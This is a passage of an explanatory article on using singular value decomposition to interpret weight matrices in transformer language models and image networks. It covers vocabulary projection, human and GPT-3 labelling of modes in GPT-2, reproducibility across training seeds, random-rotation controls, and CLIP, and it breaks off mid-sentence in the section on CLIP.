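# Explaining Neural Network Weights with Singular Value Decomposition, and How Reproducible the Explanations Are

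## What does singular value decomposition show about a weight matrix?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix, or rectangular table of numbers, as a sum of simpler matrices ordered by size. Engineers and statisticians have long used it to compress images and summarise data. Neural networks consist largely of matrices, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what trained networks compute, have applied SVD to them too. They split a matrix into its pieces, label each piece with a word or an image concept, and offer the labels as an account of what the matrix does. This account fails if the labels are wrong, and it loses much of its interest if training the same network again would have produced different pieces with different labels.

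### The matrices inside a transformer

A weight matrix W is a table of learned numbers. A layer multiplies its input vector x, which is a list of numbers, by W to get an output vector y = Wx. To compute each output number, the layer multiplies the entries in one row of W by the matching numbers in x and adds the products. The entry in row a and column b therefore sets how strongly input coordinate b affects output coordinate a. A vector is also an arrow, with a direction and a length, in a space that has as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and multiplying by W turns and stretches that arrow.

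Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the parts of a transformer in the terms that most later work has adopted. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds its result to. Each token position has its own stream, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

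The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the streams of earlier tokens to the stream of the current one. A head's QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines how much each earlier token contributes. For a current token with stream vector x and an earlier token with stream vector z, the head computes the score xᵀW_QK z, and a softmax function turns the scores for all earlier tokens into positive weights that sum to one. The OV matrix (for "output" and "value") determines what information the head copies. The head multiplies each earlier vector z by W_OV and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current stream. Each of the two matrices is a product of two thinner ones, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. Software keeps the thinner matrices separate to save computation,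 but only the products affect the output, so interpretability researchers usually study the products.

An MLP applies a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x)

The function g acts on each number separately. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of g are the MLP's neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers often credit MLP layers with adding new concepts to the stream, whereas attention mainly moves information between positions. Because g is applied between W_in and W_out, the two matrices can't be multiplied into one, so each needs its own decomposition.

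The output matrix multiplies the final state of the stream to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that every head and every MLP only adds to the stream, so the logits are a sum of contributions, one from each component.

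Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it, and many layers add a constant vector, the bias, after multiplying by the weights. An analyst has to decide how to handle both before decomposing a matrix. Elhage and colleagues ignored biases and merged the fixed part of the rescaling into the neighbouring weights. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead includes the biases by appending a constant 1 to the input vector and a row of bias values to the matrix. Both choices are legitimate, but they produce slightly different matrices and so slightly different decompositions of the same network.

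### How the decomposition works

The SVD of a weight matrix is the sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term, called a mode, has a reading direction v in the input space, a writing direction u in the output space, and a positive singular value σ. The matrix maps v to σu. All the directions have length one. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. The singular values, listed from largest to smallest, are the matrix's spectrum.

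A mode first measures how far an input x points along the reading direction v, by multiplying the matching coordinates of v and x and adding the products. The result, v·x, is large when x points along v, zero when x is perpendicular to v, and negative when x points the opposite way. The mode then multiplies v·x by σ and outputs the writing direction u scaled by that product. The matrix's output is the sum of its modes' outputs. Because the reading directions are perpendicular to each other, an input that lies exactly along one of them produces output from that mode alone.

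Textbooks call u the left singular vector and v the right one, which assumes that the input is to the right of the matrix, as in Wx. Ferrando and colleagues, like many programmers, write xW, which swaps the two roles, so papers on transformers differ on whether the left singular vector reads or writes. The terms "reading" and "writing" keep their meaning under either convention.

Geometrically, the tips of all input vectors of length one form a circle in two dimensions, and W turns that circle into an ellipse. The ellipse's longest half-axis points along u₁ and has length σ₁, and v₁ is the input that W sends to the end of that half-axis. The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* builds the modes one at a time in this way. The first input, v₁, is the unit vector that W stretches most, v₂ is the one that W stretches most among those perpendicular to v₁, and so on until W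 sends every remaining perpendicular input to zero. The outputs are then automatically perpendicular to each other too. This makes the decomposition convenient, because the modes don't interfere with each other in either their input directions or their output directions.

A QK matrix needs a slightly different interpretation because its output is a score rather than a vector. Each mode adds σ(u·x)(v·z) to the score, where x is the current token's vector and z is the earlier token's, so both u and v are input directions. The mode raises the score when x aligns with u and z aligns with v, or when both point the opposite way, because the product is positive in either case.

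A matrix has at most as many modes as it has rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The limit is far lower for an attention head. Its matrix is the product of two thin matrices, so it has at most as many modes as the head has internal dimensions, often 64 or 128. One example is GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is often studied this way.

| Matrix | Reads | Writes | Size in GPT-2 Medium | Modes, at most |
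|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV | Residual stream of an earlier token | Residual stream of the current token | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |
| QK | Residual streams of both tokens | An attention score | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 |
| MLP, first | Residual stream | Inputs to the neurons | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 |
| MLP, second | Neurons | Residual stream | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Output | Last state of the residual stream | Logits | 50,257 × 1,024 | 1,024 |

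With 24 layers of 16 heads each, the model has 24,576 OV modes and 49,152 MLP modes. Labelling them all would take a long time, but far less than labelling some 300 million individual weights.

### A matrix with two modes

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is small enough to take apart by hand. The input it stretches most points along (1, 1), since W(1, 1) = (3, 3), which is three times as long. The perpendicular input (1, −1) comes out unchanged. Scaled to length one, the two modes are:

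- singular value 3, reading and writing direction (1, 1)/√2
- singular value 1, reading and writing direction (1, −1)/√2

For the input x = (3, 1), direct multiplication gives Wx = (2·3 + 1·1, 1·3 + 2·1) = (7, 5). In the larger mode, the projection of x onto (1, 1)/√2 is (3 + 1)/√2 = 4/√2. Multiplying this by the singular value, 3, and then by (1, 1)/√2 gives (6, 6). In the smaller mode, the projection of x onto (1, −1)/√2 is (3 − 1)/√2 = 2/√2. The singular value is 1, so the output is 2/√2 times (1, −1)/√2, which is (1, −1). The two outputs add up to (7, 5). The larger mode's output depends on the sum of the two input coordinates, and the smaller mode's output depends on their difference.

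In this example, every mode reads and writes along the same direction. That happens only when a matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that stays on the same line). Trained weight matrices are almost never like that. The textbook chapter's example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), is more typical. Its larger mode reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 3), with a singular value of √45, or about 6.7. In a language model, this difference is interesting because a mode that reads one thing and writes another may connect two concepts.

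### Size is not meaning

The order of the modes matters when approximating a matrix with only k of them. Embree (2019) explains in *The Singular Value Decomposition* that keeping the k modes with the largest singular values and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank k. "Closest" means that the sum of the squared differences between the old entries and the new ones is as small as possible. That sum equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

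In the small example, keeping only the larger mode gives a matrix whose four entries are all 1.5. Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the square of the dropped singular value. The squares of the original entries sum to 10, and the larger mode accounts for 9 of that, or 90 per cent. This percentage does not necessarily measure how much the mode contributes to what the matrix does.

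That conclusion holds only if the inputs spread evenly over all directions, and the streams of a real network don't. Given the input (5, −4), the matrix returns (6, −3). The mode with the larger singular value contributes (1.5, 1.5) to this output, and the other contributes (4.5, −4.5), which is three times as long. Given (1, −1), the shortened matrix returns (0, 0). A network whose inputs mostly resembled these would depend chiefly on the mode with the smaller singular value. Later layers can also amplify a small output, and a small change to one logit can decide between two nearly tied tokens. In a weight matrix, the singular value measures only how much a mode stretches the part of the input it reads, not how often the network needs the mode or whether a person could name it. The textbook chapter's description of the modes as coming "in order of importance" therefore suits a compressed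 photograph better than a weight matrix.

### Three things "explaining a weight" can mean

Some claims to have explained a network's weights concern a whole matrix. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the OV matrices of a small attention-only model by its embedding and output matrices, so that every row and column stood for a token. They concluded that 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying, meaning that when such a head attended to a token, it made that token more likely to come next. This summary is useful but leaves out a great deal, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each multiplied-out matrix has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues hoped that the right kind of matrix decomposition would make the matrices easier to survey.

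An explanation of a single mode is more detailed but narrower in scope. It requires describing what the reading direction responds to and what effect the writing direction has, usually with a list of tokens in language models. Ahmad and colleagues argue for studying individual modes because a single head may perform several functions at once, each along its own direction. SVD does not guarantee that each mode has a distinct function, since it would also split a matrix of random numbers into perpendicular modes.

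Labelling the modes does not explain an individual entry of the matrix, because every entry is a sum of contributions from all the modes. In the example, the upper right entry is 1 because the larger mode contributes 1.5 and the smaller one −0.5. Each entry also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). All four entries have changed, but the singular values are still 3 and 1, and the modes have turned with the axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that the residual stream could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues explain that an MLP's neurons are less free to rotate, because the function g acts on each neuron separately and so ties the layer to particular axes. Much of SVD's appeal for a matrix like OV is that it picks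 out directions that do not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

### Reading weights and reading activations

All the calculations so far used only the weight matrix. This is the main practical difference between SVD and the methods that interpretability researchers use most, which study activations, the vectors inside a network as it processes a particular input. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few directions at a time, and finding those directions requires activations from a large body of text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and puts decompositions of trained weights in a separate family from probes and autoencoders.

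An analyst who works from weights doesn't need to choose a dataset, and so cannot miss a behaviour merely because the dataset never triggered it. However, a weight matrix determines what would happen to every possible input but not which inputs occur, as the example of the input (5, −4) showed. A mode with a large singular value and a clear label may still have almost no effect because the stream rarely points along its reading direction, and the analyst needs activations to find this out.

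A further difficulty is that a network can represent more features than a matrix has modes. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, and called this superposition. It works best when few features are present at once, because they then seldom interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues add that each feature must remain recoverable to within some tolerance, and that the directions must overlap, so perpendicular directions that merely fail to line up with the neurons do not count. The modes of a matrix are perpendicular and number at most n, so they cannot match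 features in superposition one for one.

The other source of doubt is chance. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step, usually on data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Repeating the training with the same seed, software and hardware should produce nearly or exactly the same matrices. With a different seed, the network may predict text about equally well using quite different matrices. A given matrix determines its SVD, apart from some freedom where singular values are equal or nearly so, but there is no mathematical guarantee that two training runs will produce the same modes.

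## How are the modes of a language model given a meaning?

The direction that a mode reads or writes in GPT-2 Medium's residual stream is a list of 1,024 numbers, which means nothing to a human reader. To turn this direction into a list of words, researchers use the output matrix at the end of the stream, which converts any vector in the stream into a score for every token. They call this step vocabulary projection. Most labels on the modes of language models come from a person, or another language model, reading such a list and naming its theme.

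### From a direction to a list of words

The analyst first decomposes a weight matrix and picks a direction that lies in the residual stream. Both directions of an OV mode lie there, but only one direction of an MLP mode does (the reading direction in the first matrix, the writing direction in the second). The other lies in the space of neuron activations, so it has the wrong number of coordinates for the output matrix.

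The output matrix has one row per token. Multiplying the matrix by the direction d gives token t, whose row is e_t, the score

s_t = e_t · d

The analyst sorts the scores (50,257 in GPT-2 Medium), reads the top-scoring tokens and looks for something they have in common.

A hypothetical model has four tokens and a two-dimensional stream. The row for "fire" is (3, 1), for "flame" (2, 1), for "the" (0, 2) and for "ice" (−3, 1). The direction (1, 0) gives these tokens scores of 3, 2, 0 and −3. Ranked by score, "fire" and "flame" come first, so "fire" would be a natural label. The opposite direction, (−1, 0), reverses the order and puts "ice" first. The direction (0, 1) puts "the" first and leaves the other three tied.

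The scores of a writing direction measure its effect on the logits. A mode that adds 2d to the stream adds 2s_t to the logit of token t, if later layers don't interfere and we ignore the final rescaling. The scores of a reading direction need a different argument. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) treats the weights as a detector. The dot product of a reading direction with a token's embedding measures how strongly the matrix would respond if the stream held that embedding. GPT-2 uses one table of token vectors for both embedding and output, so the same multiplication produces both kinds of list. If a model has two separate tables, the analyst has to choose between them.

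Either way, the method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this assumption the method's main limitation. The assumption often holds for the residual stream, because every layer adds to the same running vector. It may hold less well for vectors inside a layer, or in models whose representations rotate from one layer to the next.

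### Reading every weight as tokens

Researchers had already projected the residual stream's intermediate states and the writing vectors of MLP neurons onto the vocabulary. Dar and colleagues extended the idea to all of a transformer's weights. For an attention head in GPT-2 Medium, they multiplied the OV matrix on both sides by the table of token vectors. The result has an entry for every pair of tokens, much like the matrices that Elhage and colleagues had computed for small attention-only models. Dar and colleagues then read off the 50 pairs with the largest entries. Some heads paired words by gender or geography, others by spelling or part of speech.

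They picked these heads by hand, so the examples show that such heads exist but not how common they are. The MLP examples are also selective, because Dar and colleagues drew them from neurons whose reading and writing vectors shared at least 15 per cent of their top 100 tokens. Only about 5 per cent of neurons met that condition.

Rewriting the network's computation exactly in terms of tokens would require a true inverse of the token table. Dar and colleagues used its transpose instead, which amounts to taking plain dot products, and this choice affects every later list. Nobody can read a ranking of 50,000 tokens, so the analyst keeps only the top few. They found that the top few scores from the exact inverse represent the original vector poorly, and that those from the transpose represent it better, even though the transpose is less exact overall.

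To check the lists against the running model, the researchers gave the model 60 film reviews. At each layer, they compared the top 100 tokens of the stream with the top tokens of the layer's most active weight vectors. The overlap was larger than with a randomly chosen stream state. Some of that overlap is unavoidable for vectors that write to the stream, since the stream at a layer's output contains what they just wrote.

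Another of their experiments, which bears on reproducibility, compared two copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, that had started from different seeds. They matched the copies' layers by how well the weight vectors correlated. Each layer tended to match the layer with the same number in the other copy when the vectors were projected into token space, but the matches looked random without this projection. The vocabulary therefore gives two models a common set of coordinates even when their internal axes differ. However, the scores were averages over all the vectors in a layer, so they don't show that any individual vector recurs.

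Dar and colleagues split each attention head into the columns of its thin matrices, but those columns depend on arbitrary coordinates inside the head. Applying SVD to the product W_O W_V avoids this dependence.

### The founding study

Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture combined SVD with vocabulary projection in 2022. They had found that most word lists for individual neurons in GPT-2 mixed unrelated words, but the lists for modes were much more coherent. In layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium, the second mode of head 10 produced words about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals and reading, and the seventh about social media. Head 8 produced places, apart from one mode about computer operating systems. Head 3 had no overall theme, but it had separate modes for cold, rain, the undead and dogs. Other heads were less coherent, and several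 modes of head 2 made no sense to them.

Millidge and Black labelled the top 40 modes of the first MLP matrix in each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, 960 in all. They accepted a mode if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its listed tokens fitted one theme. They rejected lists that clearly combined two themes, and usually rejected vague ones. The work took about six hours, or about 22 seconds per mode. They estimated that labelling 50 modes for every attention head in the same model would take 100 hours at that speed.

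Millidge and Black therefore tried to automate the task with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. In one prompt, they presented the token list as a verbal aptitude test question and asked what most of the words had in common. In a second prompt, the verifier, they asked whether the proposed answer fitted the list. They counted a mode as interpretable only if the first prompt produced a theme and that theme passed the verifier. This let them cover three sizes of GPT-2 and both MLP matrices.

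| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large |
| Matrices | First MLP matrix | Both MLP matrices |
| Modes per matrix | Top 40 | Top 30 |
| From early to late layers | Almost steady rise | Noisy rise, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |
| From large to small singular values | First mode unclear, next ones best, then a decline | Roughly constant at 70–80% |

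The three models reached about the same share of interpretable modes, although the larger ones needed more layers to reach it. The two MLP matrices did not differ clearly, except in GPT-2 Medium, where the second matrix was easiest to interpret in the middle layers. Millidge and Black did not apply this procedure to attention heads, but browsed them and judged that a head's modes usually cover parts of one broad subject, whereas an MLP's modes cover many unrelated subjects. They also found that MLP modes stayed readable much further down the spectrum than those of attention heads.

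The figure of 70 to 80 per cent applies only to the top 30 modes of each matrix, which are about 3 per cent of the 1,024 modes in a GPT-2 Medium MLP matrix. Millidge and Black thought that modes beyond about the hundredth tended to be uninterpretable. Either those later modes carry little meaning, or a list of words is the wrong way to express what they mean.

The human and GPT-3 labels also disagree, as the last row of the table shows, and Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. Their prompt probably explains part of it. One of the worked examples they gave GPT-3 was a list of very common tokens, including "the", "and" and several punctuation marks, with the answer that most of these words are prepositions. The first mode of a matrix usually produces a list like this. The human labellers rejected such lists as meaningless, whereas GPT-3 had been given an example of accepting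 one. The prompt cannot explain why only the human labellers saw a decline further down the list of modes. The labels also conflict in the early layers, where Millidge and Black found most modes unreadable by eye but GPT-3 often accepted 40 to 50 per cent.

Neither set of labels is authoritative, because there were no known correct labels to check them against. Millidge and Black described their own labels as debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. They tested prompts by spot-checking GPT-3's answers on modes they already knew. Those answers depended heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. With too many positive examples, GPT-3 invented themes for meaningless lists, and with too many negative ones it rejected everything. Millidge and Black settled on mostly negative examples, but still suspected that the results overstated how interpretable the modes were. The rise in interpretability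 with depth is more credible than any particular percentage, since it appeared with both methods.

Later papers have continued to use their method. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applied it to attention heads in GPT-2 and in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposed the output matrix. Ahmad and colleagues projected OV writing directions involved in predicting gendered pronouns, but cautioned that such lists do not establish that a direction causes the prediction. Millidge and Black deleted some individual modes to see how the output changed, but most of their evidence consists of lists.

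### Common words and opposites

In most heads, the first mode lists the most common tokens in the language at one end and the rarest at the other. The output matrix may explain this ordering. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that the token vectors of GPT-2 Small line up by frequency along one direction, and *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) similarly found that a token's average predicted probability follows its position along a shared direction. Any mode that points partly along this direction will sort the whole vocabulary by frequency, as the direction (0, 1) does in the toy model.

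It is less clear why the largest singular value so often belongs to this mode. A plausible reason is that adjusting the odds of common words is useful in almost every sentence. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) reports a related observation from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where the heads that promoted tokens such as "the" and "and" produced the longest vectors. If this explanation is right, the first mode has an easily stated function, but the human labellers' rule excluded it because frequency is not a topic.

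Every mode has two ends because SVD does not fix its sign. Reversing both directions of a mode leaves the matrix unchanged:

σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ

The choice of which end of a mode is positive is arbitrary, but both ends matter because an input that points against v makes the mode write −u. In head 3 of layer 22, Millidge and Black found a mode with fire at one end and ice at the other. More often, the two ends were different aspects of one subject. They suggest that storing opposites on a single axis has little downside for the network, because both are seldom needed at once in the same text. A full label for a mode therefore needs two lists per direction, one for each end, and the analyst must match the signs when pairing what the mode reads with what it writes.

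### Attention patterns need another kind of label

Millidge and Black had much less success interpreting QK matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to. They attributed this to what these matrices do. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, whatever the two tokens are, so no list of words would describe its rule.

Molina's results for QK are mixed. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, one mode linked "self", "class" and "import" to "Python", and another linked "Video" and "minutes" to "Nikon" and "camera". In the last layer, the directions on the current token's side had recognisable themes, but those on the earlier token's side did not.

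In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) treated each direction as a feature of the stream instead of using the word list. They gave a language model samples of text that activated the direction and had it write a description. They then scored the description by how well it predicted which other texts would activate the direction. They did this for the top three modes of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta.

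In head 25 of layer 11, the second QK mode was described as "festivals, particularly Christmas" for the current token and as months, holidays and seasonal events for the earlier one. The descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00, where random guessing would score 0.143. When Cho and colleagues set this mode's singular value to zero, the head's attention from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" decreased. The first QK mode of the same head responded to phrases such as "from" followed by a place.

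At least some QK modes therefore have describable triggers that Millidge and Black's method would probably miss. But finding these triggers requires a body of text, which working from weights was supposed to avoid. Many of the directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have abstract functions that the labelling method can't express, though they may equally have no single function to describe.

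### Reading both ends of the wire

Millidge and Black's OV lists covered only the writing directions, so they showed which words a mode promotes but not what triggers it. Molina projected both the reading and writing directions for every head in layers 0, 5 and 11 of GPT-2 Small. No head in layer 0 had an interpretable pattern. One of the twelve heads in layer 5 had one, with terms from politics and chemistry, as did nine of the twelve in layer 11.

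Head 3 of the last layer dealt with jobs and industries. One of its modes read "Dairy" and wrote "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture), another read "engine" and wrote "drivers", and a third read "trading" and wrote "Sales". Other heads handled gender words, place names, first and last names, or punctuation. Such pairs explain a mode better than a list of outputs alone, because they amount to small rules that someone could check on new text.

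Molina's results for early layers are not directly comparable with GPT-3's 40 to 50 per cent, though they look much worse. Molina counted heads rather than single modes, studied attention matrices rather than MLPs, and relied on one person's judgement. A head with no visible theme could still contain several readable modes.

In a separate test in the same paper, Molina passed the vectors for "time", "life" and "world" through layer 0's heads and added each head's output to the original word's vector before reading the result. Most heads returned the same word or a close variant, but because of that addition, a head that did almost nothing would also appear to preserve the meaning.

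The poor results in early layers could come from the projection rather than the modes. An early layer writes information mainly for later layers, and that information need not resemble an output word. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, chose their layers with this in mind. Their main experiments on Llama 3.1 use two middle-to-late layers, where the stream is closest to the output vocabulary. Their method also beat a random baseline in early layers. In Gemma 2, which like GPT-2 has a single token table, they consider the projection valid in layer 4 as well. By that reasoning, GPT-2's early layers ought to be at least partly readable, which makes Molina's failure in layer 0 harder to attribute to the projection alone.

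Even a clear list captures only part of a direction. Millidge and Black built a search tool that converted words into a vector and found the modes closest to it. When they entered a mode's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the mode's direction (identical directions would score 1). Squaring the cosine shows that the vector accounted for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Some of the loss may come from the way they converted words to vectors. But Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, found the same problem in an image model, where the concepts nearest to a direction formed a coherent group but covered only a narrow part of its content.

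### Compared with what?

People are good at finding themes in word lists, so a labelling study needs some lists that should have none. Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and saw no semantic structure in the results. This shows that the output matrix does not produce neat lists for every direction. Their figure of 70 to 80 per cent would be more informative if compared with the rate at which GPT-3 and its verifier found themes in the random lists.

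The danger is greater when a language model writes the labels from text. Cho and colleagues cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) when they warn against taking their own high scores as proof that the modes are meaningful. They rely on ablations for that evidence instead.

A numerical measure of the list would remove the need for a human judge. Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis, which is calculated by subtracting the mean from each score, dividing by the standard deviation, and averaging the fourth powers of the results. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few tokens have scores far from the rest. They tested it on MLP neurons that earlier researchers had identified as encoding a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent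 in OLMo-7B, another open model.

The same calculation would work for modes, but it measures how concentrated the scores are, not whether the leading tokens share a theme. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude "glitch tokens", which the model barely saw in training, because their extreme vectors produced high but meaningless values.

Random matrices and kurtosis don't show whether the directions SVD finds are easier to interpret than others in the same subspace. An OV matrix in GPT-2 Medium can write only into a 64-dimensional subspace of the 1,024-dimensional residual stream. If that whole subspace concerns places, almost any direction in it will produce a list of places. The labels would then be true of the head but would not depend on SVD's choice of directions.

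A suitable control would take the top k writing directions and mix them with a random rotation R:

u′ᵢ = Rᵢ₁u₁ + Rᵢ₂u₂ + … + Rᵢₖuₖ

Rotating a set of singular vectors within their subspace gives new perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. An analyst could shuffle the token lists from both sets together and label them without knowing which set each came from. In a head like Millidge and Black's head 3, which has separate modes for cold, rain and dogs, rotation should mix the themes if SVD has found the right axes. In a head with a single broad subject, the rotated lists might look just as good. Many of the most attractive published examples come from heads with a single broad subject, so they are weak evidence that the individual modes are the right axes.

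No published study appears to have made this comparison for token lists. In image networks, according to *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022), earlier researchers found a network's own axes more meaningful than randomly rotated ones. The nearest equivalent for a language model is in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026). The researchers studied how Pythia-160M completes sentences in which it must work out who receives an object, and split the attention scores of the relevant heads into contributions from each QK mode. One to four modes were typically enough to account for a head's preference for a token. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

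That is good evidence that SVD's axes matter for which tokens a head attends to. The evidence would be stronger if the rotation stayed within the head's own subspace, because directions from outside it would pick up information that the head normally ignores. It also doesn't test the word labels, because a mode can account for most of an attention score without producing a readable list of tokens. For the token lists, there is better evidence that trained matrices write into meaningful subspaces than that each mode within those subspaces has its own meaning.

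## How are the modes of an image model given a meaning?

An image classifier has no vocabulary to project its modes onto. For convolutional networks, the main image models before transformers, researchers instead look for images that a mode responds to strongly. For models trained on images and captions together, they can compare a mode with words.

### Turning filters into a matrix

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image. At each position, it multiplies each filter by the patch of image underneath, number by number, and adds up the products. The weights form a four-way array, with d filters, c input channels (such as red, green and blue) and a window of k × k pixels. SVD applies only to a two-way table, so the analyst first has to rearrange the array, commonly in one of two ways.

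Each row of the flattened-filter matrix holds the ck² weights of one filter. Multiplying the matrix by a flattened patch gives the d filter responses at that position, and the layer repeats this for every patch. The sliding matrix instead multiplies the whole image, flattened into one vector. It has a row for every filter at every position, with zeros for the inputs the filter doesn't cover there, so a single multiplication produces the layer's entire output.

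The filter (1, −1), slid along a row of three pixels, detects edges by subtracting each pixel from its left neighbour. The flattened-filter matrix is the single row (1, −1). Its only mode has the input pattern (1, −1)/√2, which is the edge pattern itself, and singular value √2. The sliding matrix has rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Its two modes have input patterns (1, −2, 1)/√6 and (1, 0, −1)/√2, with singular values √3 and 1. Both matrices describe the layer exactly, but the modes of the sliding matrix are patterns across the whole row rather than the filter itself.

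Praggastis and colleagues chose flattened filters in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*. They argue that a convolution treats every patch independently and in the same way, which the sliding matrix obscures by copying each filter thousands of times. Flattening also leaves far fewer singular values to interpret. In the second layer of VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, the flattened-filter matrix has 64 singular values and the sliding matrix has about 3.2 million.

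They also tested the choice empirically. Earlier researchers had found that well-trained layers tend to have a few singular values far above the rest, and that a statistic based on this pattern predicts a network's accuracy on new images. Praggastis and colleagues computed the statistic for three families of classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that it predicted accuracy considerably better with flattened filters than with the sliding matrix. This supports interpreting the modes only indirectly, because the singular values can indicate how well a network has trained even if no single mode has a clear meaning. The sliding matrix is still the right choice for some other questions, such as how much a layer can amplify a whole image.

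### Reading a mode from pictures

To find out what a mode responds to, Praggastis and colleagues ran images through the network and measured the mode's signal, σ(v·x), for each patch x. The signals form a heatmap of where in the image the mode responds. Averaging them gives one number per image, but a strong response in one corner can then give the same average as a weak response everywhere.

A mode counted as significant for a class if its average signal passed a threshold in most images of that class, usually at least 75 per cent. Grouping the modes by the classes for which they were significant produced a hierarchy, from modes shared by many classes to modes specific to one or two. This hierarchy helps the analyst decide which modes to examine.

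The analyst examines a mode through optimised images and real ones. A program creates an optimised image by adjusting pixels until the mode's total signal is as large as possible. *Visualizing Weights* points out that this technique works for any direction, not only for single neurons. Because the program adds up the signal over the whole image, it can fill the picture with a pattern that real photographs contain only in small areas. Praggastis and colleagues therefore also looked at the real images with the strongest signals.

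In a small network that classified handwritten digits, one mode responded most strongly where black lay just to the left of white. Another responded most to patches that were mostly white with narrow black bands around the edges. In VGG-16, the optimised images for modes associated with living things had softer edges than those for vehicles. These descriptions are vaguer than the best token lists from GPT-2, and Praggastis and colleagues did not score them or compare them with descriptions of random directions. The heatmaps and real images also require a dataset.

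Davis Brown, one of the co-authors, later compared this work with Millidge and Black's study of GPT-2. Brown reported that the modes of image networks were "at times" easier to interpret than neurons, but that the first mode was systematically harder than the others. In several layers of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the first mode responded to something like fur or hair, which is common to many classes.

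This resembles the first modes of GPT-2's heads, which sort tokens by frequency. In both cases, the largest singular value belongs to a property that many inputs share. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so detecting fur is useful for a network trained on it. The first mode may therefore have a clear function that doesn't correspond to any one class. Meller and Berkouk, who also decomposed convolutional weights, found a dominant connection that runs through several deep layers of VGG networks. If this connection links the layers' first modes, it would explain why the same texture keeps appearing.

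### Giving the modes of CLIP a vocabulary

A person still has to decide what the pictures have in common. Another option is to translate a network's features into a space that also contains text. *SING* (2026) does this for ordinary classifiers, to describe the directions that have no effect on their predictions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, already has such a space. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained to place the vectors of an image and its caption close together.

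The image encoder is often a transformer. It cuts the image into patches, treats each as a token, and adds one extra token to collect information about the whole image. A projection matrix then maps the final state of this extra token into the space shared with text. An analyst can apply the same matrix to any direction in the residual stream and see which phrases lie nearby.

Gentile and colleagues based their method, SITH, on this idea. They applied it mainly to the last four layers of an open version of CLIP, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Each head's OV matrix has 64 modes, so those four layers have 4,096 in total.

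Before decomposing a matrix, they fold in the normalisation that the network applies to the stream before each head reads it. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. SITH handles these steps as follows:

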